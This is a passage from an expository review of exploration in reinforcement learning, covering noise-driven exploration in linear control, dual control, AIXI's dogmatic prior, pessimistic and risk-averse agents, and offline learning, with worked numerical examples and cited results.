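Sometimes an agent can explore almost as well as any method could by adding random noise to its inputs. In the linear-quadratic regulator, the plant is x′ = Ax + Bu + noise, where x is now a list of d_x state variables, u is a list of d_u inputs, and A and B are unknown matrices. The agent tries to minimize a known quadratic function of x and u. Simchowitz and Foster showed that a certainty-equivalent agent that adds random noise to each input has regret over T steps of at most order √(d_u² d_x T), up to logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can improve on that rate.

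Their algorithm works in periods that double in length. In each period the agent estimates A and B by least squares and follows the certainty-equivalent policy with noise added. The variance of the noise is proportional to one over the square root of the period's length.

The size of the noise is a compromise. Noise of variance σ² adds about σ² to the loss per step, or Tσ² over T steps. Less noise gives worse estimates, and *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) puts the total loss from estimation error at about 1/σ². Over 10,000 steps, leaving out constants, a variance of 0.01 gives a total loss of 100 + 100 = 200, while variances of 0.1 and 0.001 both give 1,010. With the best variance for each T, the total grows as √T, so the average loss per step falls toward zero.

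The plant's own noise keeps moving the state, so the agent learns the combined effect A + BK of plant and policy without exploring. In the example with the estimates 0.8 and 0.6, the added noise therefore has to correct only one remaining direction of error. If the agent adds a random amount e to its input, the real next state changes by e and the predicted one by 0.6e. With a noise variance of 0.01, this discrepancy is typically 0.04, against plant noise of size 1, so the agent needs a few thousand steps to detect it clearly.

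The plant is also linear, with the same A and B at every state, so a small push near the usual path reveals what a large push would do anywhere. In a maze, a step in one corridor provides no information about another, and the agent has to make the whole detour to learn what is there. Simchowitz and Foster point out that adding random actions to a greedy policy, which is optimal in the linear case, can require a number of steps exponential in the time horizon when states and actions are discrete and unrelated.

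Finally, small estimation errors do little harm, because once the estimates are close enough, the performance loss grows with the square of the error. Halving the error then cuts the loss to a quarter. In a maze, performance doesn't vary this smoothly with model error, because a single wrong entry in the model can hide a shortcut.

The agent still needs the noise. If it acted almost optimally all the time, it could not distinguish the real plant from the alternatives in which the changes to A and B cancel, and its policy would be poor on some of those. This is why Simchowitz and Foster could rule out regret that grows only logarithmically, which other researchers had conjectured was possible. Their guarantee requires a policy known at the outset to stabilize the plant, and it assumes that A and B never change. Its constants grow quickly for plants that are hard to control.

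### Deep world models

Around 2018, researchers were replacing Dyna's table with neural networks that could predict images and robot movements. *RENEW* cites work from 2018 and 2019 on model exploitation, in which a policy trained inside an imperfect model finds transitions that the model gets wrong. The policy can use these errors to get high imagined returns that do not carry over to the real environment. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, this remains a central concern, and a model with good prediction scores is not necessarily the most useful for learning a policy.

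An agent that keeps acting can correct some of its model's errors, as Dyna-Q− did when its path was blocked. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) examined this in DreamerV3, an agent whose policy trains entirely on sequences imagined by its world model. When DreamerV3 collects its own data, it visits the places where the model predicts high reward, and the new data correct the model there. Agents trained offline, on a fixed record of another agent's behaviour, get no such feedback. Their imagined results continued to differ from what happened when they acted, and the paper attributes this gap to the missing self-correction. Even errors that make the world look too good can last in these agents, because the policy learns to exploit them in imagination and never tests them in the environment during training.

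Agents that collect their own data still have the shortcut problem. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes how Dreamer-family agents overfit their models to the data their current policy produces. The overfitting is tolerable in a single fixed task but becomes a problem when the environment changes and the agent needs accurate predictions for a different policy.

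Changes on the agent's existing path are easier to detect. In the experiments of *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025), a single actuator failure or a change in gravity produced a gap between the model's predictions and the measurements. The paper cautions that such a gap doesn't by itself mean danger. The absence of a gap is only weak evidence that the model is correct, since an opportunity away from the agent's path would not produce one.

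Even collecting more data may not correct the errors that attract the agent if training doesn't use the data properly. *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses agents that choose real actions by searching in a world model but train their value estimates on the actions of a separate policy that does not search. The search and the policy can choose very different actions, and the value estimates can be too high where they differ. The search favours actions with inflated estimates, and each training update uses those estimates in its target, so the errors reinforce themselves even though the agent is still acting in the real environment.

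## Does an agent that plans its own learning also stop exploring?

Sutton's Dyna-Q+ explores because he added a bonus to its rewards, and Simchowitz and Foster's controller explores because they added noise to its inputs. A Bayesian agent can in principle explore without either, because it can plan for how its actions will change its beliefs as well as its surroundings.

Suppose an agent can choose between a familiar action that gives an average reward of 0.55 and a new one that gives a reward of 1 or 0 with an unknown probability. Its belief about the new action is equivalent to having seen one success and one failure, so it estimates the chance of success at 0.5. With one choice left, it should take the familiar action. With two choices left, taking the familiar action twice gives 1.10 on average. If the agent tries the new action first, a success would raise its estimate to 2/3 and it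 would take the new action again, while a failure would send it back to the familiar one. This plan gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.108 on average, so the agent should try the new action even though it expects a lower immediate reward from it.

This calculation treats the agent's belief as part of its situation. Researchers call the combination of a state and a belief a hyper-state. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) describes how a decision problem with unknown dynamics becomes a larger problem, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, whose states are hyper-states. A policy that is optimal in the larger problem is Bayes-optimal. The larger problem has no unknown parameters, because the agent knows how probable it considers each outcome and how Bayes' rule would change its belief afterwards. The agent can therefore decide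 how to explore by ordinary planning. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a racing driver who doesn't know how slippery the track is. The Bayes-optimal driver brakes a few times at the start to find out, although this makes the first run slower.

This is also called dual control. Klenske and Hennig trace the idea of adding the unknown parameters to the state back to Feldbaum. For the plant with an unknown gain b, the hyper-state consists of the distance x from the target and the mean m and variance s² of the belief about b. The small push in either direction that they found for the two-step problem is the first move of a Bayes-optimal policy.

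### Why exact planning is out of reach

With 100 grid values for each of those three numbers, a table of the best inputs has a million entries. If the coefficient a is also unknown, the hyper-state has six numbers (x, two means, two variances and a covariance) and the table has 10¹² entries. Problems with discrete states and actions also grow quickly. With ten states and five actions, each step has 50 possible combinations of action and next state, so there are about 10¹⁷ possible ten-step sequences. According to *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025), exact solutions are infeasible for even moderately sized problems. According to *VariBASed* (2026), even keeping the belief up to date is usually intractable.

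*EUBRL* (2025) describes a substitute that takes less computation, the mean MDP, in which the agent averages the possible worlds into one and holds its belief fixed while it plans. In the opening example, the estimate for the new action would stay at 0.5 throughout the plan, and the agent would choose the familiar action however many choices it had left. For a plant with an unknown gain, this produces a cautious controller, because the averaged world includes the spread of outcomes but no input narrows that spread within the plan. The agent still updates its belief after each real step, so it learns, but it doesn't choose actions in order to learn.

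*VariBASed* describes another approach, meta-learning, in which a large neural network learns to approximate the belief and the policy from experience with many tasks. This moves most of the computation to training, before the agent starts the task at hand.

### An approximation and its results

Klenske and Hennig revived a method that Tse and Bar-Shalom published in 1973. For each candidate value of the next input, the controller does the following:

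1. It plans a path to the end of the task by certainty equivalence, ignoring noise.
2. It predicts how uncertain its estimates will be at each later step, and how much that uncertainty will add to the cost around the planned path.
3. It adds the two costs together.

It then applies the input with the lowest total. The second step is possible because the method can calculate the new variance before the measurement, as in the plant with an unknown gain. The controller can't predict which way its estimate will move, so the method assumes that the estimate stays the same. The method therefore accounts for the benefit of a narrower belief, but not for how a surprising measurement would change the plan.

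Klenske and Hennig compared this controller with certainty equivalence, certainty equivalence plus a bonus, and an oracle that had the true parameters. The bonus controller added the predicted variance of the parameters, multiplied by a chosen weight, to its cost. They ran each controller 50 times on each of four simulated problems.

| Problem | Oracle | Certainty equivalence | With bonus | Approximate dual |
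|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant with one unknown gain, two steps | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Cart with a free period before a costly task | 1.75 | 2.49 | 2.64 | 1.96 |
| Cart with one irrelevant unknown | 7.15 | 15.72 | 20.88 | 14.33 |
| Cart whose unknowns may drift | 0.66 | 1.76 | 84.91 | 1.62 |

The numbers are average costs. In the second problem, a cart on an uneven rail had to hold its position precisely for about five steps. Its position then didn't matter for about five more, after which it had to make a series of accurate moves. The dual controller kept still at first, experimented a lot while its position didn't matter, and then moved accurately. The certainty-equivalent controller had little reason to move early on, so it began the accurate moves with a poor model. The bonus controller experimented from the beginning, when errors were heavily penalized, because its bonus didn't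 account for the later steps when position wouldn't matter.

In the third problem, one of the two unknown parameters affected only places the cart would never visit. The dual controller ignored that parameter, while the bonus controller sometimes spent effort learning it. In the fourth problem, the controllers assumed that the parameters drifted. The bonus controller kept going back to measure a parameter it no longer needed, which accounts for its cost of 84.91. A smaller weight on the bonus might have reduced this cost, but a bonus with any fixed weight rewards useful and useless knowledge alike.

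The dual controller's advantage over certainty equivalence was smaller. It is clear in the second problem, where the gap of 0.53 is several times the sampling error. In the other three, the gap is about as large as the sampling error of 50 runs, although the controllers shared random seeds, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise. Klenske and Hennig chose very simple systems to show how the controllers' behaviour differs. Their results are good evidence that planned exploration is better timed and better aimed than exploration driven by a bonus, but weaker evidence that it lowers cost much compared with not exploring on purpose.

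### Exploration from the expected cost

Some recent controllers get exploration without a separate bonus. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control*, consider a vehicle whose most efficient cruising speed depends on unknown road conditions. The controller minimizes the expected squared distance between its next speed y and the unknown best speed g, given what it will have learned by then. This splits into two parts:

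(y − average estimate of g)² + variance of the estimate of g

The first part moves the vehicle toward the speed that currently looks best, and the second favours speeds that will reveal more about g. To represent its uncertainty, the controller runs several estimators in parallel and uses their disagreement as the variance. The method needed at most 83 microseconds per decision on a typical vehicle processor, and in simulation it tracked the best speed more closely than two earlier methods.

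The controller plans only one step ahead, so it should have no reason to probe. It probes because it assumes the next measurement will match the prediction from its average estimate. Suppose the best speed is 80 or 100 with equal probability, and the next measurement will reveal which. At a speed of 90, the expected squared distance from the best speed is 100. If the controller assumes that its average estimate will stay at 90 while the variance falls to zero, this distance appears to fall from 100 to 0. In fact the estimate will move to 80 or 100, and the vehicle's speed will be 10 away from it either way. The measurement doesn't reduce the expected squared distance until the controller can choose another speed. The variance term therefore works like a bonus with a weight of one, standing in for the later steps that the calculation omits.

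### Optimal planners that stop

An agent that could plan exactly would count the value of every measurement to every later step, so it would never turn off in the way a cautious controller does, but it can still stop exploring. The classic case is Rothschild's 1974 model of pricing as a bandit, in which a seller maximizes expected discounted profit and takes full account of what each sale will reveal, yet with positive probability settles permanently on the worse price.

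An agent that plans its own learning can still stop exploring and settle on the worse option, as a small example shows. A shop earns 0.5 per customer on average at its familiar price. At a new price it earns 1 from each customer who buys, and the probability that a customer buys is either 0.7 or 0.3. The shop considers the two equally likely and discounts future earnings by a factor of 0.9 per customer. The optimal policy is to return to the familiar price for good once refusals at the new price outnumber sales by two. If the true probability is 0.7, the new price is better, but the shop still abandons it with probability (0.3/0.7)², or 0.18. A myopic shop that began with the new price would go back after a single net refusal, which happens with probability 0.43. With a discount factor of 0.99, the optimal policy waits until refusals lead by four, and the probability of abandoning the better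 price falls to 0.03. This probability is above zero for every discount factor below 1.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with deterministic rewards. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 either gives 0 forever, or gives 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the first case and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each possible step i in the second, which is 1/4 for i = 0, 1/12 for i = 1, and so on. Its discount factor is 0.9, and the values below are scaled so that a constant reward of 0.5 has a value of 0.5.

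If the agent tries action 1 once at the start and returns to action 0 after a failure, its expected value is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

which is better than the 0.5 it gets from never exploring. A Bayes-optimal agent must therefore explore at some point.

Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every switching step up to 100, and the probability that action 1 will ever pay falls to 1/103. Action 0 provides no information about action 1, so this probability stays the same however long the agent waits. Another try gives up the present reward of 0.5, which leaves at most 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 if action 1 never pays. Even if the agent assumes that action 1 would otherwise pay 1 at once and for ever, a further try is worth at most

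(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

Since this is below 0.5, the agent never tries action 1 again. By the same arithmetic, another try can be worthwhile only if the probability of success is above 1/11, so a failure at step 9 would already end exploration. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 needs a probability above 1/101 and would also stop after the failure at step 100.

In the maze with a moveable barrier, the chance that the barrier had opened kept rising until a new check was worthwhile. Here the chance that action 1 has become rewarding can also rise with time, but never above 1/103. If action 1 becomes rewarding at step 500, the agent will never find out.

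### AIXI and the dogmatic prior

Cohen and colleagues used this example as a small model of AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI's prior gives some probability to every computable environment, and more to those that a shorter program can produce. AIXI updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer can run it, but theorists use it as a standard for general intelligence. Giving every computable environment some probability does not guarantee that AIXI avoids settling on a bad policy.

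An agent that plans its own learning can still stop exploring, as Leike and Hutter (2015) proved for AIXI in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Rewards and values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For any computable policy π, however poor, and any small positive number ε, they construct a prior that gives every computable world some probability, but under which AIXI follows π for as long as it expects π to earn more than ε. They call this the dogmatic prior.

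The construction starts from ξ, the mixture of all computable worlds under an ordinary prior. It adds a world, ν, which behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π. Once the agent departs from π, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. The new prior gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2.

The proof works because no observation can distinguish ν from ξ while the agent follows π. Both worlds give every such history the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged. After any number of steps, the agent assigns probability 1/(1 + ε) to ν and ε/(1 + ε) to ξ. If it departs from π, it gets nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so departing is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If it continues, it gets what π earns in ξ, whichever world it is in. By assumption this is more than ε, so the agent continues.

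With ε = 0.1, for example, the agent assigns the punishing world a probability of 0.91 at every step. It will follow a policy π for as long as π earns 0.11, even if another policy would earn 0.9. If π is to do nothing, the agent does nothing. It then looks like a controller that has turned off, although it has planned over its whole future and accounted for everything it could learn.

Leike and Hutter also consider a task in which the agent earns 1 for each correctly predicted bit. A policy that gets only every third bit right earns 1/3 on average, and a suitable dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow this policy, although random guessing would earn 1/2. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem, because later punishment doesn't matter to it. Looking further ahead, which makes probing worthwhile in dual control, here makes the agent respond to the threat of punishment.

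Another exception is ergodic environments, in which the agent can always get back to every state, so no mistake can be punished forever. If the agent also looks further and further ahead over time, the Bayes-optimal policy approaches the best possible performance.

AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, as does a greedy agent stuck on a decoy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. Its convergence guarantee is also about prediction.

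Leike and Hutter call such a prior unnatural, but they found it hard to define a natural one. AIXI's prior depends on the programming language used to measure program length. One possible test is to accept only languages that can be translated into and out of a standard one with few extra bits. The dogmatic language could still pass. With ε = 0.1, it can run any standard program with four extra bits. Translating in the other direction mainly requires adding a description of π and ε, which is short for a simple policy such as doing nothing. The test also leaves open which language is the standard.

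### When stopping is a mistake

Leike and Hutter regard the lack of exploration as the underlying problem. A discounting agent has to start collecting reward early, when it knows little and depends heavily on its prior. It then explores too little and keeps the prior's bias. They point to agents with an added exploration component, such as Lattimore's BayesExp. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike concludes that Bayes-optimality can't be an objective standard, since a suitable prior can make almost any policy Bayes-optimal. He finds asymptotic optimality the most defensible standard. It requires an agent's expected reward to approach the best still achievable from its position, whichever computable world it is in.

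Cohen and colleagues call AIXI's decision to stop exploring reasonable. Their reason is a proof that, under one assumption about the world, an asymptotically optimal agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated because it eventually tries everything. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, although it bothered him that he might be missing something. Leike and Hutter concede part of this point, since BayesExp has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

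The shop can make the right decision and still end up with the worse price. When it gives up on the new price, it believes there is a 16% chance that this price is the better one. Among many such shops, half of them with a good new price, 16% of those that stop are wrong, so their beliefs are accurate. No other rule would earn more on average under the same prior and discount factor. Turn-off, by contrast, is a wrong decision even given the controller's own belief. In Bar-Shalom and Tse's example, the best plan for the same belief had a much lower control cost than the cautious controller's zero inputs.

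The dogmatic agent passes the test, since it follows the best plan for its belief. The belief is wrong, but the agent's own data can't reveal this. A rule of distrusting every untested belief would also reject the child's belief about jumping, which he had never tested. He did have indirect evidence, because he had seen other things fall and assumed that his body would behave like them. A prior that connects untried actions with tried ones lets evidence about the tried actions bear on the untried ones. The dogmatic prior removes that connection, because the punishing world matches the ordinary one in everything that happens before the agent departs from π. More experience with the same policy therefore can't correct the agent. It would need a different prior, or information about the untried actions from somewhere other than its own behaviour.

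## When do pessimism and risk aversion stop an agent from learning?

An agent can also stop exploring because its rule for choosing actions penalizes uncertainty. Suppose a known action pays 0.5 per round. The agent has never tried a second action, and its belief about that action's average reward is a normal distribution with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.2. It scores each action by the mean of its belief minus one standard deviation. The known action scores 0.5 and the untried one 0.4, so the agent takes the known action. This gives it no data about the untried action, so that action's score stays at 0.4 and the agent makes the same choice in every later round.

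Trying the action would have changed its score. If single rewards vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the belief falls to 1/√(25 + 4n) after n trials that average 0.6. One trial raises the score only to 0.41, but 19 trials raise it above 0.5. The agent never makes the first trial, even though by its own belief the untried action has a 69% chance of being better and would earn 0.1 more per round on average.

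An optimist that adds one standard deviation scores the untried action at 0.8 and tries it. If the action's true mean reward is 0.4, and the trials average exactly that, the optimist stops trying it after 41 trials and has lost 4.1 in total. If the true mean reward is 0.6, the pessimist loses 4.1 in the first 41 rounds and keeps losing 0.1 per round after that.

This is the closest counterpart of turn-off when an agent chooses among separate actions. A cautious controller whose estimate of the gain isn't zero still applies a small input and learns a little from it. The pessimist can't try a small version of the untried action, so it learns nothing. A greedy agent would have tried this action, which it rates at 0.6. Greedy lock-in requires misleading data or a wrong estimate, but this pessimist is stuck even if its belief is accurate.

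Looking further ahead can also improve a cautious controller, but it doesn't help a planner that judges plans by their worst case. Suppose the agent considers any average reward from 0.4 to 0.8 plausible for the action and picks the plan with the highest guaranteed total reward. In the worst case for a plan that includes trials, the action averages 0.4. Each trial then yields 0.1 less than the 0.5 per round guaranteed without trials, and its result is of no use. The agent therefore prefers the plan without trials however many rounds remain. A planner that minimized its worst-case regret would try the action, because never taking it could lose 0.3 per round, while always taking it could lose at most 0.1.

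### Unknown odds and bad odds

Pessimism, in this sense, is a response to epistemic uncertainty. Risk aversion gives bad outcomes extra weight even when the agent knows their probabilities, so it also responds to aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose the second action pays 1 with a known probability of 0.6 and otherwise pays 0. A pessimist prefers it to a certain 0.5, because only one model is plausible and its average is 0.6. A risk-averse agent may prefer the certain 0.5. For example, it might maximize conditional value at risk (CVaR), a common measure of risk that averages the worst share of outcomes. The worst quarter of the second action's outcomes are all 0, so an agent that maximizes CVaR over that quarter takes the certain 0.5.

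A million more observations wouldn't change the risk-averse agent's choice, and they shouldn't, because the choice reflects a preference rather than a mistake. But 19 observations could reverse the pessimist's refusal in the opening example.

An observer can't always tell pessimism from risk aversion by an agent's choices. Banihashem and colleagues note that a customer's low score for a product can be read as the smallest certain reward the customer would accept instead, which makes their pessimistic customers risk-averse. Each purchase narrows the confidence interval for the reward of the product that customers already buy, which tends to raise the interval's lower end, while the lower end for the neglected product doesn't change.

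### A pessimist with a mentor

A pessimist that never experiments needs another source of information. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, gave an idealized Bayesian agent a mentor, who could be a human or a policy already known to be safe. The agent has a prior over possible worlds and another over the mentor's possible policies. At each step it does the following:

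1. It ranks its world models by posterior probability and takes them from the top until they hold more than a share β of its belief. With β = 0.95 and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03, it keeps the first four, which add up to 0.97.
2. For every policy, it finds the lowest expected discounted reward in any of the models it kept, on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy with the highest such figure is the pessimistic policy, and the figure is its pessimistic value.
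3. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world.
4. If the result exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also chooses if the pessimistic value is zero. Otherwise the agent follows its pessimistic policy.

Suppose the drawn mentor would earn 0.8, the pessimistic value is 0.3, and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2. The agent then defers with probability 0.25. It defers more often when the mentor might add more, and it learns from what the mentor does. In the opening example, a mentor who sometimes took the untried action would supply the missing trials.

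The share β sets the degree of pessimism. An agent that considered every conceivable model would almost always find one in which any action is disastrous. Cohen and Hutter cite Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good.

They proved that, with probability 1, the pessimistic policy's value is at least as high as the mentor's in the long run and the probability that the agent defers goes to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 0.5. The agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

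The safety result concerns events that have never happened. Take any event E whose occurrence a program can check within certain limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β) / w

where w is the prior probability of a particular world. That world behaves exactly like the real one until E happens and gives a reward of 0 forever after. As with the punishing world in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, the ratio of the two worlds' posterior probabilities can't change until E happens. While the punishing world is among the models the agent keeps, any policy that causes E immediately has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then either finds a policy with a higher value or defers to the mentor.

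The punishing world could drop out of the kept set only if its probability fell to 1 − β or below, and the real world's probability would have to fall by the same factor. Under Bayes' rule, the chance that the true model's probability ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c, which gives the bound. If w is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires 1 − β to be less than 10⁻⁸. Having the mentor choose every action for a period first would help, because it would raise the probability of both worlds.

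Under the dogmatic prior, the punishing world keeps AIXI on a bad policy, but here it keeps the agent away from unknown disasters. The designers don't need to describe the disaster. However, the agent can't tell whether an unprecedented event would be harmful or useful, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably leave every unprecedented improvement to the mentor too. Once the mentor has caused an event, the theorem no longer gives any assurance that the agent won't repeat it.

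These guarantees don't cover how long the agent takes to match the mentor or how many questions it asks. They assume that the real world and the mentor's policy are among the agent's models, and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum. Cohen and Hutter also acknowledge that the agent is computationally intractable unless its model class is very simple.

### Blindness to success

A risk-averse agent can collect the data it needs and still fail to learn, because its training method discards that data. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) found this problem in policy-gradient methods and called it "blindness to success".

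An ordinary policy-gradient method runs a batch of episodes, each a complete attempt at the task. It then changes the policy to make actions from episodes with a high return, or total reward, more probable. A risk-averse version tries to raise the average of the worst returns, such as the lowest 5%. In a batch of 400 episodes, it then learns only from the worst 20, and each changes the policy in proportion to how far its return lies below the 5% cutoff.

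Greenberg and colleagues tested this in a maze where the agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short path crosses a zone that has a guard in 20% of episodes, and the guard takes 32 points on average. The short path gives the best average return, but the long path gives the best return in the worst 5% of episodes. During training, the standard risk-averse method took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch. None of these episodes was ever among the worst 5%, so the method never learned from them.

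In most training steps, all of the worst episodes reached neither the guard nor the target and returned exactly −32. Their distance from the cutoff was then zero, so the policy didn't change, and the next batch looked the same. Greenberg and colleagues call a run of identical returns at the bottom of the distribution a tail barrier. If it covers a share b of episodes and the method learns from the worst share a, the probability of escaping it within n training steps is at most

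n · e^(−2N(b − a)²)

with N episodes per batch. For a = 0.05, b = 0.25 and N = 400, this is below one in ten million even over a million steps. A larger batch makes escape less likely, because the worst 5% of a large batch more reliably falls inside the barrier. The bound gives no information when the barrier is only slightly wider than the share the method learns from.

The remedy has two parts. The method starts by learning from all episodes and gradually narrows to the worst 5% over the first 80% of training. Meanwhile, a sampler chooses harder conditions for the training episodes, such as a guard that appears more often and imposes a larger penalty, and the method reweights these episodes to correct for this. In the maze, the agent learned the long path only when the method used both parts. Gradual narrowing alone let the agent learn from episodes on the long path, but it also made the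 agent less averse to risk, so it still preferred the short path. Harder conditions alone left the agent blind to success.

In a driving task, the agent had to follow an erratic car that occasionally braked hard. The combined method reduced the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes by 28% compared with the baselines. The standard risk-averse method did worse on this measure than a method that ignored risk. The combined method depends on control over the training conditions, which a designer has in a simulator but often lacks elsewhere.

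### Optimism about the unknown, aversion to the known

The remedy doesn't settle how a risk-averse agent should explore. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) presents ORAC, an agent that maximizes reward while keeping the average cost of its worst episodes under a limit. ORAC trains several networks on the same experience, and each network predicts the whole distribution of costs. The spread within a prediction represents randomness in the world (aleatoric uncertainty), while disagreement between the networks shows where the agent lacks data (epistemic uncertainty).

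When ORAC explores, it lowers each predicted cost and raises the predicted reward in proportion to the disagreement. It then averages the worst of these adjusted costs, so it still avoids actions it has learned are risky. These adjustments shift its actions by a limited amount, which shrinks to zero over training.

McCarthy and colleagues used a version of the guarded maze in which the short path costs 2 without a guard and 20 with one, while the long path always costs 4. The cost limit is 5. With a guard in 15% of episodes, the short path costs 4.7 on average, within the limit, but its worst 5% of episodes cost 20, so the long path is the correct one. They trained ORAC and the risk-averse method it extends, WCSAC, ten times each per setting.

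| Probability of a guard | Method | Runs that learned the long path | Average steps to learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | WCSAC | 60% | 308,000 |
| 0.15 | ORAC | 100% | 230,000 |
| 0.10 | WCSAC | 30% | 425,000 |
| 0.10 | ORAC | 80% | 263,000 |

Under certain conditions WCSAC took neither path, even though a small bonus in one corner of the maze was meant to attract agents to the long one. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to WCSAC overestimating the cost of the long path. A method that ignored worst cases always took the short path. Results in both settings favor ORAC, but ten runs per method are too few to measure the difference precisely. Failed runs count as 500,000 steps.

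The gains were smaller on the standard benchmarks. These were PointGoal1 and PointButton1, which are simulated robot tasks with obstacles, and CityLearn, where the agent manages a building's energy through occasional power cuts. The tail cost is the average cost over the worst share of episodes.

| Task and share of episodes | Limit | Reward, WCSAC | Reward, ORAC | Tail cost, WCSAC | Tail cost, ORAC |
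|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, worst 50% | 10 | 33.8 | 34.2 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| PointGoal1, worst 25% | 10 | 32.1 | 32.8 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| PointButton1, worst 50% | 10 | 14.2 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| PointButton1, worst 25% | 10 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| CityLearn, worst 5% | 720 | −1,417.6 | −1,299.3 | 699.7 | 702.8 |

On the robot tasks, the differences in reward are smaller than the variation between runs of the same method. In one case ORAC exceeded the limit by more than WCSAC did. The maze results show that optimism can free an agent that is completely stuck, but the benchmarks give much weaker evidence that it improves one that is already learning. ORAC also doesn't guarantee safety during training, because an agent that assumes low costs where it lacks data will sometimes incur high ones.

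### When attention to bad outcomes increases exploration

In *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022) also ranked the episodes in each batch by total reward and gave the bad ones more weight, but their agents explored more than ordinary agents.

Their main weighting gives an episode at the 10th percentile about 3.6 times the weight of one at the 90th, so good episodes still count, though less than bad ones. In Greenberg and colleagues' maze, every episode outside the worst 5% had a weight of zero, including all those in which the agent took the long path.

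The policies in this study choose each action from a normal distribution around a preferred action. Its width σ determines how much the agent varies its behaviour, and it usually shrinks during training. Each sampled action a changes σ in proportion to

(1/σ) · ((a − μ)²/σ² − 1) · A

where μ is the preferred action and A is the advantage, which measures how much better the action turned out than expected. The bracket is negative for actions within one σ of μ, which are about 68% of the total. As the agent improves, these actions tend to have positive advantages, so σ falls. In bad episodes the advantages are more often negative, and an action near μ with a negative advantage makes σ larger. Extra weight on these episodes therefore slows the shrinking or reverses it.

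In six simulated robot environments, Markowitz and colleagues' pessimistic agents usually got higher total reward and lower cost than two standard methods. The same pessimism setting worked in five environments, and the sixth needed a milder one. Exploration can't fully explain these results, because another method they tested kept its actions even more varied and performed worse. They suggest that agents also benefit from continuing to work on whatever they currently do worst.

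The two findings are compatible because they concern different tasks and different weights. The robots earned reward for progress at each step, so even their bad episodes had different returns that the method could learn from, whereas most of the maze agent's worst episodes were identical. The extra exploration came from a larger σ, which varies actions around what the agent already does. This can be enough to improve a robot's movements but is a poor way to find a long detour. Unlike the lower-bound rule, neither method penalizes actions for being untried. An agent that weights bad episodes heavily could still refuse the untried action in the opening example if it also scored actions by the lower-bound rule.

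### Why pessimism helps with fixed data

In offline learning, an agent has to choose a policy from a fixed record, without collecting more data first. Suppose the record covers eleven actions. One has a true average reward of 0.6 and 100 samples, and the other ten each have a true average of 0.5 and four samples. Single rewards again have a standard deviation of 0.5. With so few samples, the highest of the ten observed averages is typically close to 0.9. An agent that picks the action with the highest observed average will choose one of these worse actions about 98% of the time. An agent that first subtracts two standard errors from each average will choose the best action nearly 80% of the time.

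Pessimism doesn't reduce learning here, because the agent has no later chance to learn. The same is true of caution in a controller with one step left. A pessimistic agent also tends to stay close to the policy that produced the data, which is useful when that policy is already in use and a replacement shouldn't do worse.

Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, studied a bandit agent that starts with recorded data and then acts for T rounds. They compared a pessimist, which takes the action with the highest lower confidence bound, with an optimist, which takes the action with the highest upper bound. The pessimist does better if the record covers the actions unevenly and T is short compared with the amount of recorded data. For example, if one action has no samples and there is only one round, the optimist tries the unknown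 action and can never use the result. The optimist does better when T is much longer than the record, or at any T if the record covers all actions equally.

The pessimist's worst-case regret is at least

min(0.07T, 0.15T/√m)

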